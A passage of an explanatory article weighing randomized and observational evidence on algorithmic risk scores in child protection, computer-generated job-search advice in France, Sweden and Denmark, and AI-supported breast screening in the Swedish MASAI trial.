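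Allegheny County hired researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool, and decided against a randomized trial mainly for practical reasons. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the researchers compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred after it. They used an interrupted time series and adjusted for changes in the kinds of families referred.

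The proportion of children investigated did not increase, but the county seemed to investigate different children. A larger share of the children investigated had a case opened for services or, if not, were reported again within two months. The investigators who opened cases did not see the score, so a high score could not have directly influenced them.

The results were less encouraging for children whose referrals the county did not investigate. If screeners were missing fewer children in danger, fewer of these children should have been reported again soon afterwards. The researchers found no overall decline in new reports, and a slight increase among children aged 4 to 6.

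That increase may have had little to do with the score. When the county introduced the tool, it also stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every reported household with a child under 7, and required one only for households with a child under 4. Call screeners also gained a larger role in recommending whether to investigate. Comparing the periods before and after therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and these other changes.

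The evaluation was also out of date when it appeared. It covered the first version of the tool, which the county had replaced in December 2018, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The first version predicted new reports as well as removals from home. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that later versions predict only removals because a high predicted chance of a new report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

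Supporters of these tools sometimes cite much larger effects. The think tank FREOPP associates Allegheny's tool with 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths of children and about 20% fewer repeat reports. These associations cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in the county. The Stanford researchers also found no overall fall in repeat reports among the children the tool was most likely to have missed.

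### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although 13.5% of residents are Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied whether the score changed how the county treated Black and white children. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool, as the department's *Ethical Analysis* (2017) records.

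Before the launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Part of that gap reflected differences in family history, but when the researchers calculated risk scores retroactively, a 6-point gap remained between children with the same score. After the launch, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap between children with the same score narrowed by 3.1. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change was in high-risk reports, where the default applied.

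Rittenhouse and colleagues checked the result for removals with a second design. They used reports of defined abuse as a comparison group because the score could not affect screening decisions about those reports. The two designs gave similar estimates.

The second design accounts for trends that affected both kinds of report equally, but it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the new rules on home visits, which applied mainly to the same reports. Those rules could have changed the racial gap if, for example, Black and white children in the reports differed in age. The evidence that the whole package of changes narrowed the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the score alone did.

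We also cannot tell from a smaller gap which families are better off. In the Stanford evaluation, the gap in cases opened for services narrowed mostly because the county opened more cases for white children, which is an improvement only if the services helped them. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer errors for both races, but they define an error by whether the county later removed the child from home. Removal is a decision by the authorities, and the current model is built to predict it, so a county could reduce errors defined this way without making children safer.

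### Using hospital records to measure harm

An agency's own count of confirmed abuse depends on which children it investigates (the selective labels problem), and a risk score may change which children those are. Repeat reports can be counted for all children, but they depend on whether a teacher, neighbor or doctor notices something and calls. Grimon and Mills avoided these problems by using hospital records in a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties.

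Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their referrals, and hospital staff had no part in the trial. Grimon and Mills obtained records of emergency visits and admissions for the whole state, so families that moved to another county stayed in the data. They left out the first 30 days after each child's referral because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit.

Hospital records are still an indirect measure of maltreatment. Most childhood injuries are accidents, and doctors recorded confirmed maltreatment only about once per 100 children. Families that feared another investigation might also avoid hospitals, which would look like an improvement in safety. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in the total number of hospital visits, which makes avoidance a less likely explanation.

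### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The software showed a score for each child in the tool group's households and emphasized the highest, but it showed no scores for control households. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again, so the control group did not have the tool during the trial, except for 80 children whose assignment changed because of a programming error.

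Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available, and may have looked at it in more. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score. The table shows later hospital visits for each of the six preregistered measures. One visit can count toward several measures.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 control children | Effect of the score | p-value |
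|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six estimates point toward less harm, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. Grimon and Mills therefore give most weight to an index that averages the six measures on a common scale, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had preregistered the six measures but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, although a count of visits for any of these reasons fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

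Much of the improvement seems to involve very few children. About 1.5% of the control group were in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the index, and access to the score reduced that share by 60%, or about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm. The p-value is 0.003, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

If the score changed the decision for one child in ten, then by the formula from the first section, each changed decision would have to lower the index by 0.5 standard deviations on average to lower it by 0.05 overall. That is about as large as the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not (0.46). An effect of that size is possible if the teams found a few children in great danger, but it is large for a decision to visit one family instead of another. The trial is good evidence that the tool helped, though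 a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

### Why the injury estimate fell from 29% to 21%

Earlier versions of the paper put the reduction in injury visits at 29%. The figure changed mainly because it now covers all 4,681 children in the trial, rather than only the 3,431 referred in the first year.

There is a reasonable argument for using the smaller group. Children referred near the end of the trial had little time to visit a hospital before the trial ended, and afterwards the teams could see scores for everyone. Including these children probably makes the effect look smaller than it would be over a longer period. But Grimon and Mills had not preregistered the restriction, and researchers who choose a group after seeing the data may pick one with an unusually favorable result. The 21% figure is therefore the safer estimate, though the 29% figure may turn out to be closer to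 the long-term effect.

The researchers also corrected two other findings. An earlier version reported highly significant reductions in health disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income. They traced that result to a problem with a statistical command. The estimated disparities still fall by 50% to 80%, but these reductions are no longer distinguishable from chance.

An earlier draft had also reported that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families relative to low-scoring ones. This pattern, which had looked like workers reacting against the algorithm, disappeared when the analysis excluded 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool.

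### How workers used the score without following it

In the corrected results, the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children when they had the score. With or without the tool, they were about equally likely to investigate children with high and low scores, partly because they often based the decision on the current allegation. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

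Teams with the tool nevertheless seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Among children who were not investigated, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, less harm among these children is evidence of a better choice. For example, if 10 of every 100 children are in serious danger and each team investigates 30, a team that finds 6 of the 10 leaves 4 in danger among the children it does not investigate, compared with 6 for a team that finds 4.

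Investigators also found injuries in 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators were not shown the score, so this too suggests that teams with the score sent them to children in greater need.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and left them more attention for the new report. The meeting notes fit this explanation. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to use words that distinguished past events from new ones. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertain language in the notes.

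The notes are only a rough guide to what people were thinking, and the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of a reminder to consider family history. A third group of teams, given a written reminder but no score, could have tested this. If a reminder worked equally well, a county could get the benefit without a predictive model.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score decided cases, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to estimate what would happen under a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

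| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Outcome known | Assume no extra harm without the visit |
| **Workers did not investigate** | Try a range of benefits from a visit | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favors the rule, since some of those children probably needed the visit. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the rule unless a visit was extremely beneficial. This suggests that letting the rule decide would not have brought a large additional gain. The difference was well within chance, so the exercise does not prove that workers with the score outperform the rule.

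A less drastic policy would let workers decide most cases but require an investigation above a certain score, much like Allegheny County's default. Among children with a score of 20 who were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. When teams could see the scores, they already found many of the children in danger, so requiring them to investigate every other high-scoring child would have added many investigations for little benefit.

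### Different responses in other counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month randomized trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score increased both foster-care placements and services for children with the highest predicted risk, but had little effect on decisions about lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

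Fewer later reports are a good sign, but they are less informative than hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents who were being reported, so placement can reduce reports whether or not the child is better off. Removal is also a much more serious step than an investigation. To judge the Northampton policy as a whole, one would want to know how the additional children in foster care fared, including their health and schooling.

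A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found its main effects among low-risk families in a large western county. From December 2021, screening teams could see the score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones because of a software limitation, which allowed a comparison between the two. With the tool available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of those they did not investigate to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects were small, varied with the method of analysis and faded over time. Decisions about higher-risk families did not clearly change.

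This comparison is much weaker than random assignment. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both groups. To estimate how much of that gap was due to the tool, the researchers needed to know how large the gap was beforehand. But the older data did not record whether a meeting took place in the morning or afternoon, so the researchers relied on adjustments for supervisors and dates. The morning and afternoon meetings also received different kinds of reports.

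Several differences between the counties could explain why similar scores had such different effects. Northampton's supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, which could lead to placements or services, while the Colorado teams decided only whether to send someone to the home. Family history may deserve more weight in the first decision than in the second, which by law often depends on the latest allegation. Allegheny County also attached a default decision to its highest scores, while the Colorado county gave its teams only a number and trained them not to rely on it alone. Kentucky's experience with bail suggests that a recommendation can change decisions even when people already know the risk level.

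In Douglas County, Colorado, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman tested a similar tool by randomly assigning it to teams on particular days. Families who were reported again could move from the control group to the tool group, so, as Grimon and Mills point out, families with repeated reports were more likely to be exposed to the tool at some point. This makes longer-term effects on children harder to measure, but the design still allows a valid comparison of decisions on a single day.

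No one has directly tested any of these explanations. A county could do so by randomly giving some teams the score alone and others the same score with a default to investigate.

### Surveillance of poor families

Critics object that these tools extend government surveillance of poor families. A family that relies on public services leaves more records with the authorities than one that pays for private help, so a model can find more signs of risk in the first family even if the children are equally safe.

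The Colorado results partly support this concern. Following the scores alone would have meant investigating significantly more low-income and Hispanic children than workers did without the tool, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm more than giving workers the tool did. When workers saw the scores but made the decisions themselves, there was no such increase, and the total number of investigations stayed the same.

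Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan describe research in which predictive models increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state and reduced disparities in others. A study of 121 counties found narrower racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. Both studies were of tools that counties used after deciding to investigate, so they may offer little evidence about hotline decisions.

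The trials also leave out some of what critics object to. Hospital records do not measure the distress of an investigation, or what it means to a parent for an agency to combine years of records into a score. These harms matter even if the scores reduce children's hospital visits.

### Biased training data

A model that predicts removals is trained on past decisions to remove children. If an agency removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the model could give Black children higher scores for the same level of danger. Leaving race out of the data does not solve this, because a family's history with the agency reflects the same past decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

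In Colorado's control group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across racial and income groups. The score therefore predicts something about children's safety as well as the agency's habits, but it could still moderately overstate the risk for one group.

For a county deciding whether to adopt a score, the relevant comparison is with decisions made without one, which may be more biased than the model. In the Colorado control group, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores. With the tool, this gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial, or about 4%, were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. In a group of 23, each child accounts for more than 4 percentage points,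 and siblings usually receive the same decision. Across all scores, the racial gap fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that estimate is very uncertain.

Northampton County's trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Allegheny County's data include far more Black families but lack random assignment. Together, the two counties' results make it unlikely that introducing a score generally causes a large increase in racial disparities when people keep the final decision. The evidence that a score reduces disparities comes mainly from Allegheny County, which changed its screening rules at the same time.

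## Computer-generated advice for job seekers in France and Sweden

Public employment services can run much larger trials than courts or child protection agencies because they register hundreds of thousands of job seekers, can advise them by website or email at little extra cost per person, and already record who finds work. Researchers in France, Sweden and Denmark have used such trials to look for effects as small as a few jobs per 1,000 people. The main difficulty in these trials is that job seekers compete with one another, so advice that helps one person find a job may prevent another from getting it.

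### Inviting people to use a website

The nonprofit Bayes Impact launched the French website Bob Emploi in 2016. The site gave each user a score for their chances of finding work and a ranked list of things to do, such as searching in a neighboring town or rewriting a résumé. It also helped users plan their search and sent them encouraging emails, but it did not list vacancies. Bayes Impact's chief executive said the site could lower unemployment by up to 10%. The nonprofit had hoped to use machine learning to discover what gets people hired, but the public employment service's records had too little information about the jobs people found and the applications they sent. Bayes Impact therefore based the advice on interviews with recruiters, caseworkers and career coaches.

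In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) tested the site with 212,277 job seekers. Anyone in France could open an account, so the researchers could not keep a control group off the site or make other people use it. They therefore used an *encouragement design*, in which a randomly chosen group is invited to use a tool. From April to July 2017, the employment service invited 56% of the sample to a 90-minute session about the site and sent them three emails.

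Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Among the people invited, 46% of those who responded were over 40, compared with 27% of those who did not, and age affects how quickly people find work. Intention to treat avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of an invitation that most people ignored. The effect of using the site comes from a division:

**effect of use = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use**

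Suppose an agency invites 1,000 people to use the site and does not invite 1,000 others. Of those invited, 300 use the site and 510 find work. Of the others, 50 use it anyway and 500 find work. The invitation produced 250 extra users and 10 extra jobs, so using the site raised the chance of a job by 10 ÷ 250, or 4 percentage points.

The division is valid only if the invitation affects employment solely through use of the site and discourages nobody from using it. The result also applies only to people who used the site because of the invitation. People who find such a site on their own may benefit more or less.

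### No detectable effect on employment in France

In the trial, 27.2% of the invited group used the site or attended a session, compared with 0.2% of the control group, a difference of 27.0 percentage points. The table shows the results 18 months after the intervention.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the invitation | Effect of use | 95% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found any job | 59.1% | +0.02 points | +0.08 points | −1.5 to +1.6 |
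| Found a job lasting over six months | 25.6% | +0.09 points | +0.35 points | −1.0 to +1.7 |
| Days unemployed | 419 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −7.5 to +4.6 |

Ben Dhia and colleagues describe these as precise null results and also found no effect in any subgroup by age, education or a wider set of characteristics. The trial rules out anything close to a 10% reduction in time out of work, which would have been about 42 days for the site's users.

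The intervals for the effect of use are less certain than they look, because the researchers counted attending a session as use. They had good reason to do this, since meeting a caseworker might help people whether or not they later opened an account. But the researchers could not find an account for about half of the people they counted as users. If only account holders could benefit, the same data would be consistent with a gain of up to 3.4 percentage points in their chance of finding a job.

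Ben Dhia publicly registered the trial only in 2022, and the entry already included the results, so it can't show which outcomes the researchers chose in advance. This would matter more if they had singled out one favorable result among many.

The site seems to have failed at an early step, because it hardly changed how people searched. Both groups spent about seven and a half hours a week looking for work. Bob Emploi often advised people to consider other occupations or places, but the invited group did not apply more widely. About 69% of the control group had been too optimistic about how soon they would find a job, and the site's score did not reduce that share. The invitation did make people slightly more likely to ask friends and family for help (by 1.7 percentage points) and to follow up on applications (by 1.0 point). These figures come from a survey that only 22% of the sample answered.

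Such process measures can improve without any gain in employment. ROA's *Motivating Job Seekers* describes a Swedish trial of motivational emails with more than 200,000 job seekers. The emails made people more likely to report their job search as the rules required, but did not help them find work, and the supportive version slightly reduced employment.

In a newer version of the French study, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment* (2026), Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that coaching may need to be paired with recommendations of specific jobs. Researchers in Sweden had already tested such recommendations without coaching.

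### Recommending vacancies in Sweden

Sweden's public employment service runs Platsbanken, a job board that carries almost all of the country's vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, built a recommender for it similar to those used by online shops. If two people had clicked on many of the same advertisements, the program suggested to each person advertisements that only the other had clicked on. It learned from the past 30 days of clicks and produced up to ten suggestions per person each day. It left out the most popular vacancies to avoid sending everyone to the same employers.

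The recommender did very well on the usual offline benchmark. Among people who could not see its suggestions, 3% clicked on its first choice on the day it would have appeared, compared with about 0.001% for a vacancy picked at random. But those people had found the vacancy without help. Recommending popular vacancies would improve this measure further while telling people little they didn't already know.

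The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and randomized both 1.9 million job seekers and 605,000 vacancies. Half of the job seekers could see suggestions, and half of the vacancies could appear in them.

| | Vacancy can be suggested | Vacancy cannot be suggested |
|---|---|---|
| **Person can see suggestions** | Suggested | Found only by searching |
| **Person cannot see suggestions** | Found only by searching | Found only by searching |

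People who could see suggestions clicked on the suggested vacancies 44% more often than the control group did, and applied to them 31% more often. They also paid less attention to other vacancies. Their total clicks rose by only 0.4%, and their total applications did not change detectably.

Employment records were available for about 245,000 people who had registered as unemployed. In the control group, 60.5% had some earnings in the months after they entered the trial. The suggestions raised this share by 0.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the effect on average earnings was not significant. An apparently later version, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching*, gives a slightly smaller increase in employment, 0.6% of the control group's rate instead of 0.7%.

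A gain of four people in 1,000 is small, but it could be worthwhile for a box on an existing web page. The interval for Bob Emploi's users in the French trial includes a gain of 0.4 points, so the two trials are compatible with equally small effects.

### Recommending employers in France

French researchers also tested a way to direct people to employers who had not necessarily advertised a job. The employment service's website La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm") uses past hiring records to predict which workplaces will soon recruit. In late 2019, the researchers emailed links to specific workplaces to about 534,000 job seekers and compared this group with 267,000 who received no email (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024, *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*).

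Over the next four months, about 19% of the control group found a job. The emails raised this share by an estimated 0.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.26. The study's summary emphasizes a 1% relative increase in finding short-term work, which is 0.14 points on a base of 15% (p = 0.09). Long-term hiring fell by 0.07 points, which could also be chance. The overall result is a fairer measure of the emails' effect.

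The researchers also randomized which workplaces were recommended to each person, so they could measure the effect of individual recommendations. Recommending a workplace made a person 18% more likely to be hired there (p = 0.03), but the chance without a recommendation was only about 0.04%. At that rate, it takes nearly 14,000 recommendations to produce one extra hire at a recommended workplace.

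The recommendations seem to have been good. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that one application in 143 to the recommended workplaces led to a job, compared with one in 386 if people had applied roughly at random to workplaces on the site. But the recommendations again changed few decisions. Job seekers applied to about 7% of the workplaces recommended to them, but would have applied to about 6% anyway. These application rates rely partly on a survey with a 26% response rate.

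### When job seekers compete for the same jobs

None of these comparisons alone shows how many jobs the advice adds to the economy, because people who receive it may take jobs that others would have gotten. Economists call this extra competition for vacancies *congestion*. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice, another 1,000 do not, and without the advice 500 in each group would have found work. The advice helps 20 more people in the first group find jobs, but 15 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people in the second, so 520 people in the first group find work and 485 in the second. Comparing the two groups suggests a gain of 35 jobs per 1,000 people advised, but only 5 more people are working. Policing trials have the same problem when crime moves from a patrolled street into a control area.

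One remedy is to randomize whole areas, so that most competitors are in the same group. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a test in which an online jobs platform tried to direct applications to vacancies that had received none. Such applications appeared to rise by 71.8% when the platform randomized individuals, but the increase was 49.7% when it randomized commuting zones. The second estimate is closer to the effect of a full launch, but its margin of error was about three and a half times as large.

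Sweden's two-sided design offers another way to detect congestion. People who could not see suggestions had no reason to favor or avoid vacancies that were suggested to others, and they applied to those vacancies at the same rate as to the rest. If they were hired less often for the suggested vacancies, the likely reason is extra competition. Le Barbanchon and colleagues found that their employment in those jobs was 1.5% lower.

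The design also separates new employment from changes in who works where. A suggestion made a person about 10% more likely to work for that employer (5% in the apparently later version). But people with suggestions neglected the other vacancies that the program had picked for them and could not show. Counting suggested and unshown vacancies together, their employment rose by only 2%. Extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but the additional jobs people applied for were harder to get, which reduced the gain by about one point. Competition among applicants for the same jobs reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

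From November 2021, the researchers also withheld the suggestions from half of the local labor markets outside Stockholm. Vacancies that could not be suggested received about as many clicks in markets with the recommender as in markets without it. This is reassuring, but at most half of job seekers in any market could see suggestions, so the trial did not test what happens when everyone can. The researchers also found no detectable increase in hiring by employers whose vacancies could be suggested, but they acknowledge that the trial may have been too weak to detect one.

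Behaghel and colleagues tried to measure congestion by recommending some workplaces about twice as often as others. So few people acted on the emails that the number of applications hardly differed between the two groups, and the estimates were too imprecise to show whether congestion occurred. They emailed two-thirds of job seekers in each of the trial's 94 local areas, so they could not compare areas to see whether advice works less well when more people receive it.

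### Varying the share of people who get advice

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial covering all of Denmark's unemployment benefit recipients, about 92,000 people. Recipients had to visit the employment service's website at least once a week, and some saw a panel of personal advice there. One version showed the number of vacancies in the occupations they had chosen, another suggested alternative occupations, and a third did both. The researchers randomly set the share of people in each region who would receive advice, then randomly chose the individuals.

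This design allows two comparisons that an ordinary trial does not. Comparing people without advice across regions shows whether other people's advice harms them, and comparing people with advice across regions shows whether they reduce each other's chances of finding work.

In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, each of the first two versions raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did no better than the control group. Advice to some recipients harmed others, because the panel directed similar people toward the same occupations. People without advice were not harmed and may have gained slightly.

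A simple comparison across the whole country would have shown only a small effect. It would have hidden that the gain was large when a small share of job seekers received the panel and disappeared when a large share did. A pilot that gave the panel to 10% of job seekers would probably have looked very successful, and the employment service might then have given it to everyone with almost no gain.

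Sweden's recommender may have caused less congestion because it suggested individual vacancies, left out the most popular ones and changed only a small part of each person's search. The difference could also be because a smaller share of people received suggestions. Crowding among Bob Emploi users could have hidden a benefit, as it did in Denmark, but this is unlikely because the site barely changed where people applied.

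### Choosing whom to advise

If advice loses its value when everyone receives it, an employment service could give it only to the people it helps most. In Denmark, suggestions of other occupations mainly helped people looking for work in occupations with poor prospects, while vacancy counts helped those whose occupations were short of workers.

*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with the French employment service. Most digital advice is based on the assumption that people search too narrowly, but the researchers identified a large group of pessimistic job seekers who searched too little and aimed too low. They tested support designed for this group alongside ordinary suggestions of occupations. The ordinary suggestions mainly helped people who had trouble dividing their attention among occupations.

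Another approach is to change how a program ranks vacancies. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, used field experiments that varied which vacancies job seekers saw to estimate a model of how people search. Ranking rules based on the model did substantially better than existing ones on the model's measure of job seekers' welfare. This is weaker evidence than a count of jobs found, because the measure depends on the model being right about how people search.

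Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) measured job finding in a randomized trial with just over 1,250 participants. Recommendations based on either past experience or a skills test tended to help, and those based on skills worked especially well for people with little experience. But even if the trial had only two equal groups and half of the control group found work, the effect would have to be about 8 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 20 times the effect in Sweden.

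## AI reading of breast screening images in Sweden

Breast screening programs, like employment services, see large numbers of people and can follow them through existing records. Patients don't compete for diagnoses as job seekers do for vacancies, so researchers can randomize individuals. A Swedish team used these advantages to run one of the few randomized trials of a medical AI tool, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which included 105,934 women.

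### Replacing most second readings

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. A second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to an estimate cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Using a second reader also doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

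In MASAI, an AI program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists displayed only after viewing the images unmarked. Radiologists could see the score from the start, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones.

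Radiologists, not the program, decided which women to recall. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of this group.

The score separated women very well, as the first 40,000 or so in the AI group show.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
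| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These counts include only cancers that the screening found. If the program gave a tumor a low score and the single radiologist also missed it, the woman received a normal result. This is the selective labels problem again, and solving it required waiting to see who became ill.

### Random assignment after the X-ray

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's imaging software randomly assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken her images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the assignment, so it could not affect how the radiographer took the images. Women learned about the trial from their invitation letters and could opt out, but the ethics authority did not require written consent. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined, so the participants closely resembled the women the program usually screens.

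The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups and knew which group they were reading. Each rolled a die before a session to choose the group, so they could not, for example, pick the AI group whenever they were tired. But, as in Dane County, what they learned from the tool could have carried over to the control cases and reduced the measured effect.

### Fewer readings and more cancers found

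Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the full screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

Most of this saving follows from the design, because about 92% of the AI group's images went to one reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues estimated that the saving for the first 80,000 women was 4.6 months of one radiologist's time. They based this on an assumed speed of 50 examinations an hour and did not measure the time spent. It was harder to determine whether a screening program could give up so many second readings without missing more cancers.

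| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no additional false alarms. In the earlier analysis of 80,000 women, the increase was 20%, just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the program, though the difference between earlier and later participants could also be due to chance.

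### Why finding more cancers may not help

The number of cancers found is closer to a process measure than to a measure of health. In a trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics, process measures improved without a detectable benefit to patients.

Some of the 76 additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms before the next screening, and finding those early could spare a woman more serious disease. Others would have grown so slowly that the next screening would have found them in time. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer of this last type is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to treatment that has risks but no benefit. Doctors usually cannot tell whether a particular tumor would have stayed harmless.

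The main concern is in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Lång and colleagues describe older computer marking systems that raised more false alarms and increased the detection of in situ cancers by 34%, without a matching increase in the detection of invasive cancers.

MASAI's results look better. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. Among the most common type of in situ cancer, there were 12 more of the highest grade and no more of the lowest. The AI also seems to have helped find more triple-negative cancers (16 against 6), an aggressive type, though these numbers are small.

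However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, concludes that the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The size and type of the tumors make some benefit plausible but cannot show how many of these women would have become ill.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

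MASAI's primary outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, these cancers are typically more aggressive than others.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test than cancers found at screening because more overdiagnosis does not make the result look better. They also include many of the tumors that screening missed, so they provide much of the outcome data missing because of selective labels.

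But an interval cancer is not necessarily a radiologist's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the earlier images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases, even when they knew the woman had later been diagnosed. If the proportion were the same in MASAI, perfect human reading would have prevented at most about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

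In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 82 interval cancers in the AI group, a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031). It comes from a simple formula:

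**sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)**

Sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, in the control group. The improvement is statistically significant, but overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the AI had helped nobody.

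Adding both kinds of cancer gives 420 diagnoses in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Because women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should have had a tumor at the start, whether or not it was found. Apart from chance, the 65 additional diagnoses must be either cancers whose counterparts in the control group will be found later or cases of overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, since the control group should catch up if the AI group's cancers were just found earlier, but the published results cover only one round.

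### What a non-inferiority trial can prove

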